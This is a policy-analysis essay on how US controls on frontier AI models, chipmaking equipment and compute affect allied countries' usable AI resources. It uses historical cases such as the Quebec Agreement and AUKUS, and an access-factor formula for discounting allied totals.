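Allied businesses can buy most American models on much the same terms as American businesses. Restrictions fall mainly on new models with strong hacking abilities, which developers now tend to release in stages. In June, for example, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the list with officials.

EU officials have obtained several of these models through direct talks with the companies. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before Mythos 5. Such an agency can look for weaknesses in European systems, but its access doesn't extend to every bank or power company that might want to do the same. Anthropic had also planned to add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Project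 Glasswing.

Britain's position has changed twice since the summer. Anthropic initially offered its newer Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Then, in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

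The White House dropped the request in October. American developers may again share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on a Telegraph report. Sharing remains voluntary, as it has always been.

The September request grew out of a wider American system for testing models before release. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework, and in early August the administration completed it, with a focus on hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, says the review period is 30 days, down from an initial 90. If American testers used all 30 days and the developer released the model the next day, British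 testers who had to wait for them would have no time to find problems before the launch.

The administration has not published the framework. In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the companies that had read it were the big ones. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), say the framework is voluntary in name only. A White House official denied in July that the government approves releases. However, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, cites two people who said officials had begun choosing which organisations could use new models.

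A developer may break no law by ignoring a voluntary framework, but Anthropic's experience in June gives it good reason to cooperate. The bigger problem for allies is that the framework has no public text. A Japanese ministry can look up whether it needs a licence to import a chip, but it has no published rule on when it may use the next Mythos or whom to ask.

### A short emergency or a lasting warning?

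The direct loss in June was probably small. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, or 5 percent of a year. If other models could do 90 percent of its work, a user would have lost about 0.5 percent of the model's value for the year, plus the trouble of switching. AI Frontiers judged at the time that Europe was not significantly worse off, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and remained on sale. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been out for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily.

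AI Frontiers also predicted correctly that the controls would not last. One reason was that Anthropic's foreign employees are crucial to developing its models, so an order keeping them from its best work would have slowed Anthropic along with everyone else. This gives the allies some protection against a long ban that is equally broad, but not against a narrower one that exempts foreign staff, as the letter of 26 June did.

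Kerry thinks even a short embargo does lasting damage. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and saw foreign customers start to look for alternatives to American technology. Washington changed its practices, but the distrust remained and still affects data transfers. Kerry adds that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control. Many of these countries wanted to do this well before June, so these numbers don't measure the embargo's effect.

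The two views are compatible because one is about what the allies lost and the other is about what they learned. Axios points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, and with its September request Washington again put American users or testers first, as it had in June. Both restrictions ended within weeks.

A company can protect itself while still using American models by keeping a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a British firm gains 10 units a year by using a frontier model instead of the best one it could run itself, and that it would lose 30 units if the model were suddenly withdrawn. Using the frontier model makes sense unless the firm expects a withdrawal more than once every three years. If keeping a second model ready costs 2 units a year and cuts the loss from a withdrawal to 5 units, the backup is worth having if the yearly chance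 of a withdrawal exceeds 8 percent. After 2026, a cautious firm could easily estimate the chance to be that high.

For ordinary business use in peacetime, an analyst should therefore discount allies' access to American models only slightly. The discount should be larger for defence, because the models Washington is most likely to hold back are the ones an ally would most want during a large cyberattack, when even a two-week delay could be very damaging. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in June that the best models were already in use in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

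Models that allies can't use still give them some protection. If an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and releases a fix, a bank in Milan can install it the same day. But no one in Project Glasswing is likely to check software that the bank wrote for itself.

### What could replace an American model?

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download and run a copy. No government can switch that copy off from abroad. A German hospital could run such a model on its own machines and avoid sending patient data to America. AI Frontiers puts these models only months behind the most advanced ones, which is close enough for most work in the European economy.

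Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. They could therefore replace Fable 5 for a company that writes software or summarises documents, but they couldn't replace Mythos 5 for an agency that needs to find hidden flaws before a skilled attacker does.

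A downloaded copy doesn't improve by itself, and a Chinese developer could stop publishing new versions. The buyer also has to trust a model whose training it can't inspect. A company with American customers faces a further risk because the US government has considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI firms, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026).

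Chinese substitutes also complicate the comparison between the coalition and China. If a Dutch company moves from Fable 5 to Kimi, its output may hardly change, so losing American access may do the Netherlands little harm. But an analyst can no longer attribute that output to the coalition's own AI inputs, and a Chinese developer has gained a user. An American control meant to keep dangerous abilities from China could therefore strengthen Chinese companies in allied markets.

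Allied developers offer a safer but usually weaker alternative. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan can serve customers who care more about control than about having the best model. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its national security data gradually to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency is already replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision.

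Building a European rival to the best American models would cost far more. Meta alone expected to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget. Even so, Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, well under 1 percent of what Meta expected to invest. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, set a more modest goal at the G7 summit, urging the democracies to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first.

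AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could instead make itself harder to cut off. Anthropic is so short of compute that it agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a data centre owned by its rival xAI. If European sites ran a large part of Anthropic's service, an American order to cut off European users would put more of the company's business at risk. Building that capacity would take years, for the reasons that generally delay data centres in Germany and Britain, and the American government might still decide that the order was worth the damage to Anthropic.

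Even a home-grown model may not end dependence on American companies. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, which competes with large American providers, told Chandler that the British government spends 90 percent of its cloud budget with them. AI developers can also depend on these providers. Ineffable Intelligence, one of Britain's most promising AI laboratories, has signed an agreement to build its models on Google's cloud.

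## Can allied governments coordinate well enough to act together?

The objection's third premise is that coordination between governments does not make up for the inputs that law and policy keep from crossing borders. Allied governments have coordinated on sensitive technology before. They pooled the most during a world war, and the country with the larger share mostly set the terms. Agreeing on what to withhold from a rival should be easier, because no country has to send an ally anything. But the United States and the Netherlands now openly disagree even about that.

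### The atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out how to build an atomic bomb. A British committee concluded that July that a bomb was feasible, and in October President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. British officials thought they had more to give than to gain, and responded coolly. By the end of 1942 the American project was far larger and needed British help much less. In January 1943 the Americans cut back the information they shared with Britain.

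Winston Churchill got the exchange restored through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in August 1943, 22 months after Roosevelt's first offer. Neither country could use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. In return for the exchange, Churchill let the US president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

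The two countries then pooled people, knowledge and uranium ore. About two dozen scientists from Britain went to the American laboratory at Los Alamos, which tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Americans kept control of the factories and told the British very little about how to produce plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later judged the British contribution helpful but not vital.

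In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it, but it ended within two years. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the secret Quebec Agreement, but they knew that a British physicist who worked on the project in Canada had spied for the Soviet Union.

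Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Talks on renewed sharing collapsed in 1950 after another spy, Klaus Fuchs, confessed to passing on secrets from Los Alamos. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Congress changed the law in July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The new law allowed the closest sharing only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons by themselves, so Britain had to repeat much of the American work before benefiting from it. The agreement that followed is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew it periodically.

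Adding British and American atomic knowledge together would have given a roughly correct estimate of what the allies could use in 1945, but a badly wrong one for the next 12 years. The comparison with AI is loose, because governments owned the bomb project and had no customers for it. American AI companies want foreign buyers, so they have a reason to resist a new law like the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of atomic information.

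### AUKUS and the American arms rules

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. One part will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and the other covers joint work on AI, quantum technology, hypersonic missiles and other military technologies. The three countries already shared intelligence more closely than almost any others, so sharing technology should have been easier for them than for most allies.

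American arms-export rules hindered cooperation. They required a licence for most transfers of military technology, even to Britain or Australia, and they applied to an item wherever it went. If a British company put a controlled American part in a drone, it needed American permission to sell the drone to Australia. According to one widely quoted estimate, complying with the rules cost Britain nearly half a billion dollars a year. Australia's government expected relief from them to be worth A$614 million to its economy over ten years. Neither figure is likely to include the value of joint projects that companies never started because of the rules.

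Congress authorised an exemption in December 2023, on condition that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to America's. To qualify, Australia made it a crime to pass some controlled technology to many foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. Easier sharing with its two partners therefore depended partly on new restrictions on sharing with other countries.

The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the announcement of AUKUS. Australia's government said that, under the exemption, more than 70 percent of the American defence exports covered by the arms rules would no longer need a licence. But only approved companies and people can use the exemption, and it excludes a list of sensitive technologies, including much missile technology. Naval nuclear propulsion comes under a separate agreement.

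The results so far are modest. In April 2023 the three countries flew drones together in England, exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. This was before the exemption from the licensing rules, so those rules did not prevent small trials. The rules matter more when companies want to develop and manufacture something together over several years. Australia should receive its first American submarine in the early 2030s, but whoever is president then must first certify that the transfer won't weaken America's own undersea forces.

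### Keeping chipmaking equipment from China

Allies can restrict what China buys without moving any inputs between themselves, because each government only has to stop its own companies from selling. For this purpose, the allies' combined total matters less than the share of the world's supply that the cooperating governments control.

The number of governments that must agree depends on the product. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the Dutch government can block their sale almost by itself. American and Japanese companies both make etching machines, which cut patterns into a wafer. If only the United States bans sales, a Chinese chip factory can buy from a Japanese company. If a ban needs five governments, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about a third.

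In March 2025 Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared what governments can legally do. Every government they studied controls items on lists that groups of countries have agreed, mainly to stop the spread of weapons. But the main group for such technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs unanimity and includes Russia. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the group's rules forbid it to single out a country. Controls on advanced chips and equipment therefore depend mostly on national powers:

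| | Can it control extra items by itself? | Can it restrict named companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes; it has done so for chip equipment several times since 2023 | Only through sanctions |
| Germany | Yes; it added some inspection and etching equipment in 2024 | Only through sanctions |
| Japan | Yes; it added 23 types of chip equipment in 2023 | Yes, but mainly over weapons of mass destruction |
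| South Korea | Perhaps, with other countries, since a change in its law in 2024; it had not done so for advanced chips | Only those under UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chip equipment for China in particular | Yes |

The European Union can't fill the gaps, because its members issue export licences. It can make them require licences, but a national government may approve every application.

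Two American powers had no real equivalent in any of the five. One lets Washington control foreign-made goods if their production depends on American technology. If a country lacks this power, a company may be able to avoid its controls by producing somewhere else. When Japan restricted sales of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. The other power lets Washington forbid Americans to help Chinese companies make advanced chips, even with uncontrolled equipment. Because the five had no comparable power, a Dutch or Japanese engineer could legally give help that an American could not.

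Even when governments agree on export controls, delays in applying them leave a gap. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands announced similar controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile machines, which can make chips for years. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

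Allen and Goldston distinguish a government's legal authority from its capacity to enforce the rules and its will to use them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned for its export-control office in 2025, yet it was struggling with outdated computer systems. As for will, allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they restricted trade using existing powers they had previously thought insufficient. A government that says its law doesn't allow a control may therefore conclude otherwise once the threat seems serious enough.

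Allies are reluctant partly because their companies would lose sales to China. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went there in the first three quarters of 2024. Allies also fear Chinese retaliation. Some have tightened their rules anyway. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies. But the United States has since weakened its own case. An American rule of January 2026 lets Nvidia apply to sell H200 chips to China, so allies may reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales of machines.

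### Agreed or imposed?

Some members of Congress want to close the remaining gaps without waiting for the allies. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries.

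The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. People in the country are also concerned about possible damage to ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that opposing the bill was a matter of national interest. He first wants to keep the measure out of the annual US defence bill, because he thinks its inclusion there has made it much more likely to pass.

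Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany is home to two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026). These accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an obvious interest in a quarrel between allies, but they quote the officials directly and rely partly on reporting by POLITICO and Reuters.

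Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls are effective and that there is no leakage. This is hard to reconcile with the CSIS findings, because EU members could not put a Chinese chipmaker on an export blacklist, at least as the law stood in 2025. The gap the senators point to is real. But persuasion has worked before, though slowly. The Netherlands restricted exports of its most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, after American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the risks, and it has added further controls since.

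If the MATCH Act passes, the coalition's rules may soon look much more alike. Washington can enforce them as long as European machines depend on American parts and technology. But doing so would also give ASML and its suppliers a reason to reduce that dependence, and give the Dutch government less reason to adopt the next control voluntarily.

### What has Pax Silica produced?

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts seven countries that signed the founding declaration at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The declaration isn't binding, so this rapid growth shows less commitment than the same growth in a treaty would.

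The initiative now has several parts, which carry very different commitments:

| | Who has joined | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 countries by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains, with no binding duties |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries by August 2026 | Support for wider access to AI and more digital infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries in November 2026 | Five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure, with no immediate trade restrictions |
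| Proposed fund | Unclear | $250 million, with the financing still unclear |
| Cargo checks in Panama | Unclear | A $50 million project, with the financing still unclear |

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) is the source for the details of the San Francisco Declaration, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) is the source for the two sums. Even if fully paid in, the $250 million fund would be about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona.

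The ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan are not on the list, although it is hard to protect chip technology without them. Signing also didn't protect Singapore from a new American restriction. Within days, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going there.

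Pax Silica could still be useful, because working groups give officials a place to share lists of suspicious buyers or warn each other about a shortage, and neither requires a treaty. For the allied total, though, an analyst should count only what the members build or change. So far, neither the declarations nor the proposed fund has clearly added any chips.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union should find it easier to pool resources than a looser coalition, because it has a common budget, courts and a single market. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for AI gigafactories, very large data centres that could train frontier models. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, proposing 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

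A year later, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues pointed out, no construction had begun. The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 and offers support for up to seven sites. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each. If all seven go ahead, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, about six times as many as OpenAI's Abilene site was running in December 2025.

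The bidders originally had until 12 November, but the organisers extended the deadline a week before that date. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, now lists 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027 in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Before the extension, the Commission expected to choose the winners by early 2027 and expected construction to start that year.

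By the February deadline, two years will have passed since the announcement, as long as a typical American project in the Carnegie model takes to go from approval to operation. If a German site were approved in spring 2027 and took the model's 42 months, it would start running in autumn 2030.

The headline funding of €30 billion is also uncertain. Stan (2026) explains in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that about €10 billion should come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. More EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which member governments have not yet settled.

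Private consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and participating governments will buy computing time from them. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed the agreement to buy jointly. This pools demand, so a small country could use a site it couldn't afford alone. Governments will still have to agree on where the seven sites go, and 16 countries have hopeful bidders.

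The chips will probably come from the United States. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the winning bidders, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Europe's largest attempt to pool compute therefore depends on an ally outside the pool.

### Proposals for deeper pooling

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to carry out the largest AI training runs in highly secure facilities. It would begin with a pilot project, expand gradually if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Governments and companies would join partly to get access to scarce chips.

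Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by one company or one state. It would also avoid some of the barriers to moving inputs, since researchers from several countries could work on one large cluster. The Quebec Agreement worked similarly, and it illustrates the biggest obstacle, which is that the host country could shut its partners out. If the cluster were in Texas, American law would apply to it, and Congress or a later president could end foreign access. A Canadian or Japanese government would therefore want its own copy of the model, or at least a guarantee of continued access, but each extra copy would make theft easier.

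The companies may not want to join either. In 2024 Belfield expected the largest training runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. But the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend on that scale in 2026 alone, without help from allied governments. Washington could make access to chips conditional on taking part, but it would need a strong reason to force its most successful companies into a shared project. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for such institutions weakens if progress comes to depend less on huge concentrations of compute.

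CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that many governments can run one expensive facility for decades. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Its members share the cost roughly in line with national income, and each has one vote on the main decisions. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so members have little reason to argue over who gets to use them. Its budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year is also far smaller than the cost of frontier AI.

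The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would require less coordination, because governments would not need to agree on who owns a shared model or where to put it. Each country would keep its own data centres but speed up permits for investment from allies. Governments would coordinate industrial policy for critical minerals and other parts of the supply chain where non-democracies have leverage, do joint research on AI safety and security, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents.

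The most valuable part of the proposal depends on domestic politics. A promise to Washington won't get a transmission line built in South Korea or overcome local opposition to a data centre in Virginia. Countries would also still compete for the same investment, chips and transformers. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer each government a selfish reason to act, because a country that speeds up its own approvals gains even if its allies do nothing. That gives their proposal a better chance than one that requires every country to move at once.

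### Counting political will

Doshi accepts that the Trump administration has damaged America's alliances, but thinks they can recover, as they did after President Nixon's opening to China alarmed Japan in the early 1970s. Even the Trump administration has felt it needs allies, he says, and Vice President Vance has called for a trading bloc to break China's hold on critical minerals. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 made the need more urgent, because they forced Washington to retreat on some of its own trade and export controls. Doshi wants an economic version of NATO's mutual defence clause, under which all the allies would respond if China put pressure on one of them.

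According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, he also advises governments to start with small projects, work with different groups of countries on different problems, and get Congress to put commitments into law, because a new president can easily reverse an executive order. The atomic case supports that last point. An agreement between two leaders didn't survive a change of president and a new law, while the 1958 arrangement, which Congress had approved, has lasted for 68 years. But Congress also wrote the McMahon Act and is now considering the MATCH Act, so American legislation can also constrain allies.

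In the Carnegie Endowment report *Legacy or Liability?*, Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) welcome Campbell and Doshi's broader view of alliances but want more attention to what allies are willing to do. They note that Japan may worry about China without adopting Washington's preferred strategy. They assess seven allies in eight areas, including technology controls, chip supply and military support, and consider each ally's will to help as well as its capacity. They also weigh the risk that an ally could draw the United States into a war.

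Japan comes out best. It can help in all eight areas and is very important in seven. Australia's willingness has grown but is not steady. South Korea has large economic and military resources but has been reluctant to use them against China. Germany's car industry has invested heavily in China, which makes it harder for German leaders to take a tougher line. The ratings date from October 2025, before many of the disputes of 2026, and Chivvis and colleagues call them subjective. They also warn that allied leaders will stop supporting American aims if Washington keeps undermining their trust, and think its broad tariffs have already done some damage.

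A government's willingness to cooperate can also vary by subject. The Dutch government has been willing to restrict ASML's exports itself, but not to let the US Congress restrict them. The Carnegie report rates seven allies but leaves out Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and the Netherlands, although they are two of the governments whose cooperation matters most for advanced chips.

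## How far should the allied total be marked down, and China's too?

An analyst who wants one figure for the coalition has to turn export rules, visas, order books and political will into a percentage. The simplest way is to give each partner an access factor between 0 and 1, which is the share of its input that the user could apply to a given purpose in the time available:

usable total = own input + (partner's input × access factor), added up over all partners

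A factor of 1 means the border makes no difference, and a factor of 0 means the partner's input adds nothing. There is no accepted estimate of these factors for any AI input, so the analyst has to guess them. The method is still useful because it shows when a bad guess matters.

### Choosing an access factor

A factor is the product of several parts. Suppose American law lets a Dutch company rent 90 percent of the computing time in Virginia, other customers have already reserved 80 percent of that, and half of the rest becomes free before the company's deadline. The access factor is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 if only the export rules are counted.

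The analyst also has to decide which inputs belong to which country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can hold. Switzerland is linked to nine of them through companies headquartered there, but to only one through production on its territory. Vietnam is linked to one through its companies and to four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

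### Installed compute and chip production

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 at 14 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the United States and less than 5 percent for the European Union. If the world total is 100 units and the EU had 5, countries outside these three had 6. Counting all 6 as partners' compute brings the allied total to 86, which is generous because some of it was in countries that few people would put in the coalition. With an access factor of 0 for every partner, an American user still has 75 units, a discount of 13 percent from the allied total. With a factor of 0.5, the discount is about 6 percent.

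Newer figures give a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the other 18 percent all belonged to partners, a factor of 0 would discount the allied total by 20 percent.

The 75 and 72 percent estimates use different methods, so the drop doesn't show that America's share has shrunk. The older estimate counted large known sites. The newer one relies mainly on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

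Counting by owner makes the discount even smaller. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If American companies own half of the 18 units outside the United States and China, and can use all of that half but none of the rest, they would have 81 of the 90 units, a discount of 10 percent.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI competition as "fundamentally a two-country race", which fits installed compute fairly well but not chip production. The bank itself lists exposed supply chains as a limit on America's lead in hardware. In 2022 Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, South Korea had 31 percent and the United States had practically none, according to a 2024 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting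 Group. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 percent of that market and America's Micron has the rest, according to Rhodium Group.

If every partner has the same access factor, the formula becomes very short:

discount = partners' share of the allied total × (1 − access factor)

| Input and user | Partners' share | Discount at factor 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
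|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute since 2022, American user | 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| High-bandwidth memory by headquarters, American user | 85% | 85% | 43% | 9% |
| Advanced logic capacity in 2022, American user | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Installed compute in 2025, EU user | 94% | 94% | 47% | 9% |

For an American user of compute, at most a fifth of the allied total depends on access to other countries' resources, but for chip production nearly all of it does. The memory row overstates the US share, because Micron has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

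The logic row is out of date because TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production in late 2024. The industry association and the consultants expected the American share to reach 28 percent by 2032. Even then, an American user without access to foreign fabs would lose a little over 70 percent of the allied total.

The right factor for Taiwan's chip output is close to 1 in an ordinary year and close to 0 during a blockade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so other suppliers could not quickly replace the lost output.

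The comparison with China changes just as sharply. According to Rhodium, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC. If a tenth of TSMC's capacity were in Arizona and the US lost access to all foreign fabs, it would have only slightly more TSMC capacity than Huawei and SMIC have together, though Arizona's chips would be better.

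### The same sum from Germany

Suppose Germany has 1 of the EU's 5 units of compute in 2025, and a German company has a factor of 0.8 for the rest of the EU and 0.5 for everyone else:

1 + (4 × 0.8) + (75 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.5) = 44.7

The company's discount is 48 percent of the allied total of 86 units. If the factor for the United States fell from 0.5 to 0, the company would have 7.2 units and the discount would be 92 percent. Raising the factor to 0.6 would give the company another 7.5 units, more than all of the EU's compute. If the EU removed every remaining barrier between its members, the company would gain 0.8 of a unit.

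A German minister might still care more about the 5 units than the 75. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute gives a country or bloc some leverage, if it can credibly threaten to take that share offline. They compare this to the position of OPEC's oil exporters. A usable total leaves out this bargaining power, which depends on what a country can withhold. The Netherlands has little compute, but ASML gives the Dutch government more influence over the coalition's chip supply than a count of the country's data centres would suggest.

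### What is the total for?

The markdown depends even more on the purpose than on the country. The ranges in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them:

| Purpose | What to count | Partners' access factor | Markdown of the allied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one frontier model | Compute that one developer controls at linked sites | Near 0, except for sites the developer owns or rents | 70 percent or more |
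| Running AI across allied economies | All installed compute that serves allied users | 0.8 to 1 in peacetime | Under 20 percent |
| Denying China chipmaking equipment | World supply under governments that take part | Near 0 or near 1 for each type of machine | From almost nothing to almost everything |
| Replacing chips after a war stops Taiwan's output | Complete production lines outside Taiwan | 0 for Taiwan, uncertain for the rest | 90 percent or more at first |

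The discount for a frontier model comes mostly from compute being split among companies inside the United States. Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If the allied total is 90 percent of the world's, Google has 28 percent of it, so the discount is at least 72 percent, even before subtracting the compute Google uses to serve customers. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, even as a group, although their share is growing.

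The access-factor formula therefore overstates home inputs. It counts them in full, as if the US government or a single American company could use every chip in the country. For a project that needs a lot of compute under one organization's control, the analyst should apply an access factor to home inputs too.

Running existing models is much easier to divide between countries. A data centre in Finland can serve Finnish hospitals while one in Ohio serves American banks, without any pooling. The main loss comes when allies with too little compute of their own cannot rent enough from abroad. But Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that some of the compute in allied countries runs Chinese models. A measure of the reach of American and allied models should exclude that compute.

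Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment China buys, according to Rhodium, so a ban by all their governments would hurt Chinese chipmakers. The MATCH Act would also cover servicing and spare parts, without which the machines already in Chinese fabs would gradually fail. But the allies' leverage is shrinking. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell at an average annual rate of 3 percent, while sales of China's top five grew by 36 percent.

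Washington may not want to use the power fully either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two futures, one in which the United States trades away its technology controls in deals with China and one in which it enforces them strictly, and expects something in between. The factor for the United States itself could therefore be below 1.

In a war over Taiwan, the allies would lose most of their leading chips at once, including those made in Arizona but still sent to Taiwan for packaging. China would suffer too. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The estimate covers semiconductors throughout the economy, so it is a poor guide to AI data centres. But it does suggest that an analyst who marks down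 the allied total for such a war should mark down China's too.

### What border costs inside Europe suggest

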